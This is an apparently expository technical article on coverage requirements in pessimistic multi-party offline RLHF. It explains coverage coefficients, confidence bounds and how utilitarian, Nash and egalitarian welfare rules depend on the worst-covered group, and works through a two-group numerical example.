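# Per-group coverage requirements in pessimistic multi-party offline RLHF

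## What is multi-party offline RLHF, and what does it mean for data to cover a group?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, usually a language model, on people's judgments of its output. Most often, a person reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. The reward model gives any response a numerical score, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. In offline RLHF, the comparisons form a fixed dataset, and developers collect no new ones during training.

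Standard RLHF fits a single reward model to everyone's comparisons, as if they all wanted the same thing. Multi-party RLHF allows their preferences to differ. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024), one of the first papers to analyze this problem, considers M parties, or groups, each with its own reward function. A group may be one person or a larger body represented by several of its members. Every comparison is labeled with its group. The learner outputs a single policy, a rule that maps each prompt to a response, for all the groups, whereas personalization gives each user a different model.

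Group labels matter because the preferences of groups that disagree can cancel out. Zhong and colleagues give an example with three responses and two equally large groups. One group values the responses at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other at 0, 1/2 and 1. If the comparisons are pooled, every response wins half of its contests, so a single reward model cannot tell the three apart and may by chance favor an extreme response that gives one group nothing. With labels, a learner can recover both rankings and choose the middle response as a compromise.

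### From comparisons to reward scores

The Bradley–Terry model links preferences to rewards. Let $R_m(s,a)$ be the reward that group $m$ attaches to response $a$ on prompt $s$. The probability that a member of the group prefers $a_1$ to $a_0$ is the logistic function of the reward difference:

$$P_m(a_1 \text{ preferred to } a_0 \mid s) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(R_m(s,a_1)-R_m(s,a_0))\big)}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred. The response with the higher reward is preferred about 67% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.7, and about 95% of the time when they differ by 3. These probabilities depend only on the difference, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of them. Comparisons can therefore show how much more a group values one response than another, but not how much it values either in absolute terms.

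A learner also needs some way to carry information from responses that people compared to responses that they did not. Zhong and colleagues take theirs from the single-group analysis by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Each prompt and response has a known vector of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$, and the reward is linear in those features:

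$$R_m(s,a) = \theta_m \cdot \phi(s,a) + C_0.$$

In a language model, the features usually come from the pretrained network with its last layer removed, and all groups share them. The weights $\theta_m$ are specific to group $m$, and the learner has to estimate them from that group's comparisons (later sections discuss what other groups' comparisons can add). Frozen features are a simplification that makes the analysis possible; developers often keep training the whole network during reward learning. The constant $C_0$ cancels from every comparison, but it keeps all rewards positive, which one of the welfare rules below requires.

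### One policy, several values

The value of a policy $\pi$ for group $m$, written $V_m(\pi)$, is the average reward that group $m$ assigns to the policy's responses over the distribution of prompts. A welfare rule combines the $M$ groups' values into one score, which is used to choose a policy. The utilitarian rule takes the average of the values, the Nash rule takes their geometric mean, $(V_1 V_2 \cdots V_M)^{1/M}$, and the egalitarian rule takes the smallest.

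These rules can disagree. Suppose one response gives two groups the values 1 and 0.1, and another gives each of them 0.5. The utilitarian rule picks the lopsided response (0.55 against 0.5), while the Nash rule (0.5 against 0.32) and the egalitarian rule (0.5 against 0.1) pick the even one. If we add 10 to all the values, the Nash rule picks the lopsided response instead, because the geometric means become 10.54 for the lopsided response and 10.5 for the even one. We cannot determine the right constant from comparisons. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of $C_0$ can change which policy is best, and they state all their guarantees for one fixed choice. They also give every group the same weight whatever its size, and call this a normative choice.

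The target policy is the one that maximizes true welfare under the chosen rule. The suboptimality of a learned policy is the target policy's true welfare minus the learned policy's.

### A running example

This example has one prompt, two groups, and three possible responses: A, B, and a reference response that both groups value at 0. Both groups value B at 0.7, but the majority values A at 0.9 and the minority values it at 0.35. All the rewards that matter are positive, so the example doesn't need $C_0$.

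B is the target under every welfare rule. It gives both groups 0.7, so its average, geometric mean and minimum are all 0.7, while A's are 0.625, 0.56 and 0.35. Any mistake here therefore comes from the data, not the choice of rule.

The majority compared A and B with the reference 450 times each. The minority compared A with the reference 96 times and B only 4 times.

A learner that ignored the group labels would tend to get this wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A would win about 69% of its 546 pooled contests with the reference and B about 67% of its 454, so a single reward model would on average rank A first. This happens because most of A's comparisons came from the majority, which likes A more than the minority does. Zhong and colleagues found a lasting loss of this kind in a simulation with 24 groups, three prompts and nine responses. Each group compared eight of the responses with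 the ninth, and half of the groups supplied twice as many comparisons as the other half. One pooled baseline counted every comparison equally, and another rescaled the data so that every group had the same total weight. Both kept a substantial welfare gap as the data grew. Since equal weights did not close the gap, the loss came from the missing labels and not just from the unequal counts, at least for groups designed to disagree.

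### Which directions the comparisons reach

Keeping the labels means estimating each group's weights, and how well a learner can do that depends on which pairs the group compared. For comparison $i$ in group $m$, let $x_{m,i} = \phi(s,a_1)-\phi(s,a_0)$ be the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The group's answer depends on its weights only through $\theta_m \cdot x_{m,i}$, so each comparison is a noisy measurement of $\theta_m$ along one direction. The covariance matrix of feature differences collects these directions over the group's $n_m$ comparisons:

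$$\Sigma_m = \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i=1}^{n_m} x_{m,i}\,x_{m,i}^{\top}.$$

For any unit vector $u$, the number $u^\top \Sigma_m u$ is the average of $(u\cdot x_{m,i})^2$. It measures how much the two items in each compared pair differ along $u$. If it is zero, no pair in the group's data has items that differ along $u$.

The data provide no information about a group's weight in such a direction. In the running example, let A have the feature vector (1, 0), B the vector (0, 1) and the reference (0, 0), so that a group's two weights are its rewards for A and B. If the minority had never compared B with anything, every feature difference in its data would be (1, 0) or (−1, 0). Changing the minority's weight on B from 0.7 to 5, or to −5, would then leave the model's probability for every recorded answer unchanged. No fitting method could use the data to choose between these weights, and no number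 of further comparisons of A would help. The only constraint on the weight on B would be whatever limit on the size of $\theta_m$ the analyst assumed at the start.

Coverage is a matter of degree, ranging from directions that nobody compared to directions that people compared often. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, draws the features of a dataset as dots on a plane. When the dots spread out in every direction, the data cover the plane. When they gather in a narrow band, the covariance matrix has a small eigenvalue in the direction across the band, and estimates along that direction are poor. When they lie on a line, that eigenvalue is zero.

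### The coverage coefficient

Not every direction matters. To know what a policy is worth to a group, a learner needs only the part of $\theta_m$ that bears on that policy's responses. Write $\bar\phi$ for the target policy's average feature vector, the mean of $\phi(s,a)$ over prompts when the target policy picks the response. The coverage coefficient of group $m$ is

$$C_m = \big\|\Sigma_m^{-1/2}\,\bar\phi\big\|_2 .$$

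Because of the inverse, $C_m$ is large when $\bar\phi$ points in a direction where the group's compared pairs hardly differed. Zhong and colleagues use the largest $C_m$ across the groups, $C^*$, and call it a concentratability coefficient.

The formula looks less arbitrary next to the error it controls. From a group's comparisons the learner computes an estimate $\hat\theta_m$ and a confidence set around it: all weights $\theta$ for which $\|\Sigma_m^{1/2}(\theta-\hat\theta_m)\|_2$ is at most some radius $\Gamma$. The radius limits the error on pairs like those in the data. The quantity of interest is a different one, the error in the target policy's value, $(\theta-\hat\theta_m)\cdot\bar\phi$. Inserting $\Sigma_m^{1/2}\Sigma_m^{-1/2}$ between the two vectors and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

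$$|(\theta-\hat\theta_m)\cdot\bar\phi| \;\le\; \|\Sigma_m^{1/2}(\theta-\hat\theta_m)\|_2\;\|\Sigma_m^{-1/2}\bar\phi\|_2 \;\le\; \Gamma\, C_m .$$

So $C_m$ determines how much error on the pairs that a group compared can become error on the value of the learner's target policy. Some $\theta$ on the edge of the confidence set attains the bound, unless the assumed limit on the size of $\theta$ excludes it.

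Coverage is therefore always coverage of some policy. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) stress that in the linear case the data need to cover only one direction, the policy's mean feature vector, and not every direction its responses use. If a policy's responses to two equally common prompts have features (1, 1) and (1, −1), the mean is (1, 0), so the second feature does not affect the policy's value. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies people who misreport their preferences to steer the result. Its bound on welfare loss requires coverage of the target policy only, but its bound on what a person can gain by lying requires that person's data to cover every policy, since a lie could lead the learner to any policy.

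$C_m$ can be infinite because of a feature that doesn't affect the choice between responses. Zhu and colleagues describe two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference between the responses is (0, 1), so comparing them never varies the first feature, and the coefficient for the response (1, 1) is infinite. With a single group, however, the first feature is irrelevant to the choice because both responses share it. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference vector from all features before computing the coefficient, and as a rule of thumb they suggest the most common feature vector in the data. In the running example the reference response is at (0, 0), so subtracting it changes nothing.

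### Widths for the two groups

A simple proxy for the width of the uncertainty in a group's reward for A is one over the square root of the number of comparisons between A and the reference in that group's data, and likewise for B.

| Group | Response | True reward | Comparisons with the reference | Illustrative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | A | 0.9 | 450 | 0.047 |
| Majority | B | 0.7 | 450 | 0.047 |
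| Minority | A | 0.35 | 96 | 0.102 |
| Minority | B | 0.7 | 4 | 0.5 |

The coverage coefficient gives the same figures. The target policy chooses B, so $\bar\phi = (0,1)$. Half of the majority's 900 comparisons involve A and half involve B, so $\Sigma_m$ is diagonal with entries 0.5 and 0.5. The majority's coefficient is $1/\sqrt{0.5}$, about 1.41, and dividing by $\sqrt{900}=30$ gives 0.047. For the minority's 100 comparisons, the diagonal entries are 0.96 and 0.04. The minority's coefficient is $1/\sqrt{0.04}=5$, and dividing by $\sqrt{100}=10$ gives 0.5. For a policy that chose A, the minority's coefficient would be only 1.02, so the minority's data covers A well and B badly.

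These widths correspond to a radius $\Gamma$ of $1/\sqrt{n_m}$, and they understate the uncertainty. The error bound that Zhu and colleagues prove also grows with the number of features and with the confidence level. It contains a further factor of at least 4, because a yes-or-no answer reveals little about a reward difference. Even an ordinary standard error for the minority's reward for B, from four comparisons at a true difference of 0.7, is about 1.06, roughly twice the figure in the table. The example is meant to show the ratio between the groups' widths for B, which hardly depends on such refinements and is the square root of 450/4, or about 10.6.

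The example also assumes that each estimate equals the true reward. The width is then the gap $u_m$ between a group's true value and the lowest value its confidence set allows. A pessimistic learner must account for this gap because it picks the policy whose lowest plausible welfare is highest.

### Few comparisons, the wrong comparisons, few people

People who call a group's data thin may mean any of several things, and the remedies differ.

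The simplest cause of poor coverage is that the group supplied few comparisons. The minority has 100 and the majority 900. Even if the minority had split its 100 evenly between A and B, its smaller sample alone would have made its width for B $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.141, three times the majority's.

The rest of the gap, from 0.141 to 0.5, arises because 96 of the minority's 100 comparisons involve response A, which the target policy does not use. Adding 10,000 more comparisons of A with the reference would leave the minority's width for B at 0.5. Its coefficient $C_m$ would rise from 5 to about 50 because B's share of the data would shrink, but the larger sample size would exactly offset that rise. A coverage coefficient can therefore mislead in either direction when read without the sample size.

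Coverage also depends on which responses were compared with each other, as well as how often each appears. If the minority had compared A with B 100 times and neither with the reference, the data would give a good estimate of the difference between A and B but would not show whether both are much better or much worse than the reference. A chain of comparisons can replace a direct one. If the minority had compared A with the reference 96 times, B with A 96 times, and B with the reference never, its width for B would be $\sqrt{1/96+1/96}$, or 0.144. Zhu and colleagues state the general condition for a single prompt whose responses share no features. The data determine all the reward differences if the graph of responses, with a link between any two that people compared, is connected.

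Neither $\Sigma_m$ nor $C_m$ shows whether only a few people supplied a group's data. Both depend on which responses the group compared, not on the answers, as Kleine Buening and colleagues point out, so they don't depend on who gave the answers either. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat each of $k$ labelers as a party with its own reward. Their bound on the welfare loss has one term that shrinks like $\sqrt{d/k}$ and another that depends on the number of comparisons per labeler and on the worst-covered labeler's coefficient. The first term arises because their method uses the median of the labelers' weights, whereas welfare is defined by the average, and it vanishes when all labelers share the same reward. It does not measure how well a few labelers represent a larger group, because the paper assumes that the labelers represent the population.

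Zhong and colleagues likewise let several people answer for a group and model all the answers as coming from one reward function. If two people supplied all 100 of the minority's comparisons, every width in the table would stay the same. The estimates would then converge on what those two people want, and more comparisons from them would only narrow the widths around those preferences.

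## What does a pessimistic learner do when one group's data is thin?

With a single group, a learner that ignores uncertainty uses maximum likelihood to find the weights that make the recorded answers most probable, then chooses the response with the highest estimated reward. Estimates for rarely compared responses vary widely, and some are far too high. The learner tends to choose these overestimated responses, so one or two lucky answers can put a poor response first. A pessimistic learner subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimate before ranking. The result is a lower confidence bound, the lowest value that is still plausible given the data.

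### One lucky comparison

Zhu and colleagues prove that more data does not always solve the problem. Their counterexample has one prompt, four responses, and two relevant features, whose true weights are −1 and 0.1.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

All but one of the group's $n$ comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature, so the learner estimates the second weight well. Its estimate of the first weight depends on the one remaining comparison, between responses 2 and 3. Response 2 is much worse than response 3, but under the Bradley–Terry model it still wins about 27% of the time. When it does, maximum likelihood normally sets the first weight to the largest positive value that the assumed limit on the weights allows. The learner then ranks responses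 1 and 2 highest, picks one of them, and loses at least 1 compared with response 4. Zhu and colleagues show that the average loss is at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1. For large $n$ it is about 0.27, and more comparisons of responses 1 and 2 would not reduce it.

Their remedy, pessimistic maximum likelihood, keeps the same estimate $\hat\theta$ but scores each policy by its worst case over the confidence set. If $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of policy $\pi$'s responses and $\Gamma$ is the radius of the set, the score is

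$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat\theta\cdot\bar\phi_\pi-\Gamma\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\bar\phi_\pi\big\|_2 .$$

The learner returns the policy with the highest score. The second term is a penalty, the radius times the coverage coefficient of that policy. (Where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has no inverse, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it.)

In the example, the coefficients of responses 1 and 2 grow like $\sqrt n$ while $\Gamma$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so their penalties do not shrink as $n$ grows. With a radius as wide as the theorem requires, the penalty outweighs the inflated estimate. Response 4 has a coefficient close to 1, so its penalty vanishes as $n$ grows. Although nobody compared response 4 with anything, the learner can estimate its value because it differs from response 3 in the same way as response 1 differs from response 2. With little data the pessimistic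 learner may choose response 3, whose score is 0, and lose 0.1, but with more data it chooses response 4.

### What the guarantee requires

The proof that pessimism works takes a few lines. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy, $\pi^*$ the target policy and $\hat\pi$ the policy that the pessimistic learner returns. Then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

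The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score. If the true weights lie in the confidence set, the last bracket cannot be positive either, because the score is then a lower bound on the true value. The sum is therefore at most the first bracket, which is how far the learner underrates the target policy, and it does not depend on overrating of other policies. The true weights and the worst-case weights each lie within $\Gamma$ of the estimate, so this gap is at most $2\Gamma C$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient of the target policy.

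For the radius, Zhu and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ it is enough to take

$$\Gamma = c\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, n}},\qquad \frac1\gamma = 2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB},$$

where $c$ is a constant, $L$ limits the length of the feature vectors and $B$ the length of the weight vector. The factor $1/\gamma$ is about 9.5 when $LB=2$ and about 57 when $LB=4$. It grows so fast because people who almost always prefer the same response reveal little about how much better they think it is.

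Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. If $\Lambda$ is at least 2, there are more than six features and $n$ is large enough, every learner has a suboptimality of at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem where the target policy's coefficient is at most $\Lambda$. Their construction has $d/3$ prompts with three responses each. For every prompt, the group often compares the second response with the third but rarely compares the first with the third. The first response is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second, and there are too few comparisons to tell which. This lower bound matches the upper bound up to constant factors, so if the coefficient doubles, a learner needs four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

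Pessimism helps because it reduces what the data must cover. Jiang and Xie contrast two guarantees. A learner that optimizes its estimates without adjusting for uncertainty needs all-policy coverage. Its bound depends on the largest coverage coefficient among all the policies it might choose, because it might overrate any poorly covered policy. A pessimistic learner needs only single-policy coverage, meaning coverage of the target policy. In the four-response example, the largest coefficient grows without limit while the target policy's stays near 1.

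The bound also holds with any other policy in place of the target. If the data covers the best response poorly but the second best well, the learner is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the second best. This is useful when data is thin, but it does not guarantee that the learner will come close to the best response.

### Two groups

Zhong and colleagues extend pessimism to several groups. They build a separate confidence set for each group's weights and score a policy by its lowest welfare over all combinations of weights from those sets. Welfare never falls when one group's value rises, and each group's weights vary independently of the others', so the worst combination gives every group its lowest plausible value. The policy's score is therefore the welfare rule applied to those lowest values.

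The running example from the previous section shows how this can go wrong. Its true rewards and widths give lower bounds of 0.853 for A and 0.653 for B for the majority, and 0.248 for A and 0.2 for B for the minority. The minority compared A with the reference 96 times but B only 4 times.

Under the egalitarian rule, A scores 0.248 and B scores 0.2, so the learner picks A. The true minimum is 0.35 for A and 0.7 for B. The minority therefore gets half of what B would have given it, even though its own lowest plausible value determined the choice. The learner also picks A under the other two rules, by wider margins (first row of the table).

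| Data | Egalitarian: A, B | Nash: A, B | Utilitarian: A, B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.248, 0.200 | 0.460, 0.361 | 0.550, 0.426 | A |
| 10,000 more majority comparisons | 0.248, 0.200 | 0.469, 0.371 | 0.567, 0.443 | A |
| 21 more minority comparisons of B | 0.248, 0.500 | 0.460, 0.571 | 0.550, 0.576 | B |
| True welfare | 0.350, 0.700 | 0.561, 0.700 | 0.625, 0.700 | B |

The second row splits the 10,000 extra comparisons evenly between A and B. They shrink the majority's widths from 0.047 to 0.014, which barely changes the scores. Using them all on B would not help either. Even if the majority's values were known perfectly, A would still beat B by 0.574 to 0.45 under the utilitarian rule and by 0.472 to 0.374 under the Nash rule. The minority's width of 0.5 keeps B's score low, and majority comparisons do not reduce that width in a method that estimates each group separately.

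Raising the minority's comparisons of B from 4 to 25 cuts that width to 0.2 and reverses all three choices. One extra comparison is enough to reverse the egalitarian choice, four the Nash choice and twelve the utilitarian one. The utilitarian rule needs the most because it counts in full how much more the majority likes A, so B needs a higher score from the minority to overtake A.

Pessimism guarantees that the chosen policy's true welfare is at least its score, provided the confidence sets contain the true weights. In that case, A gives the worst-off group at least 0.248, while the best guarantee for B is 0.2.

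### Four noisy answers

Every estimate so far has equaled the true reward, so a plain learner, which ignores uncertainty, would correctly pick B. Real estimates from four answers are much noisier.

The minority's true reward for B is 0.7, so B wins each contest with the reference about 67% of the time. Three wins out of four give an estimated reward of 1.10, two wins give 0, and four wins put it at whatever limit the analyst has set. If the other three estimates in the example are accurate, the plain learner picks B when B wins at least three of its four contests. Otherwise it picks A, the wrong response, which happens in about 40% of datasets under any of the three rules.

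The pessimistic learner's choice depends on whether its intervals are wide enough to be valid. If B won three of the minority's four comparisons, the illustrative width of 0.5 would give B a lower bound of 0.60 for that group, and the learner would choose B, as the plain learner does. A proper 95% interval is much wider. Even if B won all four, the interval for its chance of winning would start at about 40%, which corresponds to a reward of −0.42. The minority's interval for A starts at about −0.06, so under the egalitarian rule the pessimistic learner picks A whatever the four answers are. It also picks A under the utilitarian rule. With intervals this wide and estimates equal to the true rewards, the minority would need 27 more comparisons of B to reverse the egalitarian choice and about 50 to reverse the utilitarian one.

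If the minority is instead indifferent between B and the reference, its true reward for B is 0 and A becomes the target under every rule. B still wins at least three of four contests by chance in 5 cases out of 16, and in those cases the plain learner gives the minority a response it values no more than the reference. The pessimistic learner never does this, but with only four answers it cannot tell this minority from one that likes B, and it withholds B from both. This protects the first group from a barely tested response, but it denies the second a response it would have liked and rarely had the chance to judge.

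The plain learner's average loss under the egalitarian rule is about 0.14 in the first case and 0.11 in the second. The pessimistic learner's is 0.35 in the first and zero in the second.

### Is pessimism the right default?

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, find the same tie in a more general setting. They compare pessimistic, plain and optimistic rules for choosing among $k$ options from stored numerical rewards, with a different number of records for each option. An optimistic rule adds the allowance for uncertainty instead of subtracting it. Up to logarithmic factors, all three rules have the same worst-case loss, which is one over the square root of the number of records for the option with the fewest. No rule is best on every problem.

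This is compatible with the results of Zhu and colleagues, because the two papers take the worst case over different problems. Zhu and colleagues consider only problems where the data cover the target to a stated degree, and on those problems pessimism succeeds where plain estimates can fail. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of records and let the rewards vary freely, so their worst case can include a best option that hardly anyone tried. A pessimistic learner then picks a poor option that was tried more often, as it does for the minority in the running example.

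Xiao and colleagues give a reason to prefer pessimism when there are many options. Pessimism does well whenever at least one good option is well recorded, whereas optimism needs records of all the options that are worse than some good one. If chance decides which of $k$ options are well recorded, the bound for pessimism beats the bound for optimism with probability at least $1-1/k$, which is one half for two options and 90% for ten. The same argument applies against the plain rule. The argument is weaker for small groups, because chance may not decide which responses a group has judged. If developers mostly collect comparisons of responses that suit the majority, the responses a minority would prefer may be the ones that are missing.

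Another line of work drops the explicit pessimism penalty. Developers usually train a language model with a term that penalizes drift from a reference policy, typically the model before RLHF. This term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that with this term, plain estimates are enough and the data need only cover the target policy. The number of comparisons needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy then grows like $1/\varepsilon$, compared with the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$ without the KL term.

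If $\pi_0$ is the reference policy and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under any reward function $f$ is proportional to $\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta f(s,a)}$, where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty for departing from $\pi_0$. No response can therefore become more than $e^\eta$ times as likely as it was under $\pi_0$, however much its reward is overestimated. This limit is a factor of 7.4 at $\eta=2$ but about 22,000 at $\eta=10$, which restrains very little.

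Zhu and colleagues had already suggested that this kind of regularization can substitute for pessimism in practice. But Wu and colleagues analyze a single source of preferences, and they measure success against the best policy under the regularized objective, not against the welfare maximizer. The penalty also keeps the trained model close to the reference policy even where data is plentiful. If the reference policy gives response B one time in a thousand, then at $\eta=2$ the trained model will give it at most about seven times in a thousand, even if the minority has compared B ten thousand times and its preference for B is beyond doubt.

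## Why does the worst-covered group set the bound under some welfare rules and not others?

Zhong and colleagues prove the same bound for all three welfare rules. With high probability, the learned policy's suboptimality is at most a constant times the largest coverage coefficient, $C^*$, times a confidence radius that shrinks as the groups supply more comparisons. They conclude that the choice of rule mainly affects the social criterion, not how hard the rewards are to learn. But their proofs contain sharper intermediate bounds that differ by rule, and only the egalitarian one contains a maximum.

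All three proofs begin the same way. A pessimistic learner loses at most the gap between the target policy's true welfare and its pessimistic score. Let $V_m$ be the target policy's value to group $m$ and $u_m$ the width for that value. If $W$ is the welfare rule, then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\; W(V_1,\dots,V_M)-W(V_1-u_1,\dots,V_M-u_M).$$

The question is how far each rule falls when every group's value drops by its width.

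### The utilitarian rule: an average, rounded up

Under the utilitarian rule, the right-hand side is $\frac1M\sum_m u_m$, the average of the widths. This average appears in the proof by Zhong and colleagues, who then bound each width by the radius times $C_m$. The maximum enters only in the last step, when they replace every $C_m$ with $C^*$.

In the running example, the widths for response B are 0.047 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority, so their average is 0.274 and their maximum is 0.5. Replacing the average with the maximum can loosen the bound much more when there are many groups. If 99 groups had the majority's width and one had the minority's, the average would be 0.052 and the maximum would still be 0.5.

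The bound still depends on the worst-covered group under averaging, because the average width is at least the largest width divided by $M$. With two groups, the minority alone contributes 0.25 of the 0.274. The table shows how far B's score falls below its true welfare of 0.7 for three datasets. The last column uses unequal weights, which are discussed below.

| Data | Utilitarian | Nash | Egalitarian | Utilitarian, weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
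|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.274 | 0.339 | 0.500 | 0.092 |
| 10,000 more majority comparisons | 0.257 | 0.329 | 0.500 | 0.062 |
| 21 more minority comparisons of B | 0.124 | 0.129 | 0.200 | 0.062 |

Adding 10,000 majority comparisons, split evenly between A and B, lowers the average from 0.274 to 0.257, and adding more could never bring it below 0.25. Adding 21 minority comparisons of B instead lowers it to 0.124. A bound that used the average would still depend mostly on the minority here, but the majority's extra data would lower it slightly, whereas that data doesn't change the maximum.

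These gaps are upper limits on the loss. With the given data, the pessimistic learner picks A and actually loses 0.075 under the utilitarian rule, 0.139 under the Nash rule and 0.35 under the egalitarian rule.

### The Nash rule: widths relative to values

The geometric mean falls further when a low value drops than when a high value drops by the same amount. To first order, the gap is

$$W\cdot\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\frac{u_m}{V_m},$$

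where $W$ is now the target policy's true Nash welfare. Each width therefore carries a weight proportional to one over the group's value. Suppose the target policy gives one group 0.9 and another 0.3. A width of 0.1 then costs about 0.029 if it belongs to the well-served group and 0.087 if it belongs to the badly served one.

In the running example, B gives both groups 0.7, so the weights are equal and the first-order gap is the plain average of the two widths, 0.274, while the exact gap is 0.339. The approximation is too low because the minority's width is most of its value, and the geometric mean drops faster as one of its terms approaches zero. If the minority had compared B only twice, its illustrative width would be 0.707, its lowest value would be negative, and the Nash score would be undefined without a larger constant $C_0$.

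The weights disappear from the final theorem in two steps. Zhong and colleagues first use the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to show that the gap is at most the pessimistic welfare times the average of $u_m/(V_m-u_m)$, which is 0.465 for B. They then replace every denominator with one floor that all the values exceed, and the pessimistic welfare with one ceiling. With a floor of 0.2 and a ceiling of 0.7, the bound for B is 0.96, which is more than B's entire welfare.

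Other analyses of fair learning also reduce the welfare rule to a single factor. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, studies pessimistic offline learning from numerical rewards and bounds the loss by the uncertainty in the data times a number $C_F$ that depends only on the fairness function. A single factor has to be large enough for the worst point in the range of values. *Tight Lower Bounds for Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) illustrates the drawback for learners that choose several options at a time. Adding the options' separate intervals and multiplying by the steepest slope of the reward function gives an interval that is accurate where the function is steep and much too wide elsewhere. The Nash rule is steep only where some group's value is close to zero.

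How much steeper Nash welfare is for a badly served group depends on the constant $C_0$. Adding 10 to every value in the running example lowers the exact Nash gap for B from 0.339 to 0.276, almost the utilitarian figure. The simulation by Zhong and colleagues uses $C_0=8.5$. With the rewards they list, every policy gives every group a value between about 7.4 and 12, so no group's width can count more than about 1.6 times as much as another's. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about a Nash rule that strongly favors badly served groups.

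### The egalitarian rule: a maximum with slack

Zhong and colleagues handle the minimum with the lemma that the smallest entry of one list exceeds the smallest entry of another by at most the largest difference between corresponding entries. This bounds the gap by $\max_m u_m$, so here the maximum enters the argument from the start.

Even so, the maximum of the widths is often larger than necessary. The following refinement is not in their paper, but it takes only one line. Write out the gap and move the first minimum inside the second:

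$$\min_k V_k-\min_m\,(V_m-u_m)\;=\;\max_m\Big[u_m-\big(V_m-\min_k V_k\big)\Big].$$

The term in round brackets is group $m$'s slack, the amount by which the target policy serves group $m$ better than the worst-off group. A group's width counts only to the extent that it exceeds this slack. The right-hand side is never negative, because the worst-off group has no slack.

For B in the running example, both groups have the value 0.7, so neither has slack and the bound is the full 0.5. If the minority instead valued B at 1.1, its slack would be 0.4 and the bound would fall to 0.1 with no new data. If the minority valued B at 1.3, its lowest plausible value would be 0.8, above the majority's 0.653. The majority would then set the bound at 0.047, and more minority comparisons of B would not change it. Thin coverage therefore increases the bound most when it affects the group that the target policy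 serves worst.

Slack compares one group's value with another's, so it depends on the starting points of the groups' rewards, which preference comparisons don't determine. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) makes the same point about absolute welfare thresholds. In the running example, all values are relative to the reference response. If they are measured relative to response A instead, B is worth −0.2 to the majority and 0.35 to the minority, while A is worth 0 to both, so A replaces B as the egalitarian target. The linear model with one $C_0$ for all groups fixes a starting point by assumption.

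The number of groups also affects the bound differently under the three rules. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Mandal and Gan, analyzes learners that gather numerical rewards as they go. Its bound on the total loss grows with the number of agents under Nash welfare, because the proof adds up the agents' errors, but not under minimum welfare. Zhong and colleagues use the geometric mean, which divides that sum by $M$, so adding well-covered groups does not raise their bound in this way.

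### Whose width counts, and how much

The averages above weight the two groups equally, although the majority supplied nine times as many comparisons and may have many more members. Zhong and colleagues say that other weights are possible but do not analyze them. The utilitarian rule is simple to extend. If group $m$ has welfare weight $\lambda_m$ and the weights sum to 1, the gap is $\sum_m\lambda_m u_m$.

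With a weight of 0.9 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority, the gap for B is 0.092, a third of its value under equal weights. Much of the bound's dependence on the minority therefore comes from counting groups equally, which is a normative choice. Still, even at these weights, 21 more minority comparisons of B reduce the gap about as much as 10,000 more majority comparisons do.

The weights also change the target. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, A has a weighted welfare of 0.845 and B has 0.7, so the learner should choose A, for which the gap is 0.053. B remains the target only if the minority's weight exceeds about 0.36. The lower data requirement comes from giving less weight to the minority's welfare, so a developer who chose the weights to make the bound smaller would have unintentionally decided how much that welfare should count.

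A developer can instead give a group little weight and still protect it by requiring a minimum average reward. Latham and Moharrami maximize a target population's reward, minus a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, while requiring a protected group's average reward to reach a threshold. A policy certainly meets the threshold if the protected group's estimated reward minus its allowance for uncertainty does. Suppose the minority in the running example must receive at least 0.4. B's true reward for the minority meets this minimum and A's does not. With the given data, the minority's lower bounds are 0.248 for A and 0.2 for B, and no mixture of the two reaches 0.4 either. Twenty-one more minority comparisons of B raise B's bound to 0.5, whereas majority comparisons leave it unchanged. A hard minimum therefore makes the protected group's coverage decisive, however small that group's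 weight in the objective.

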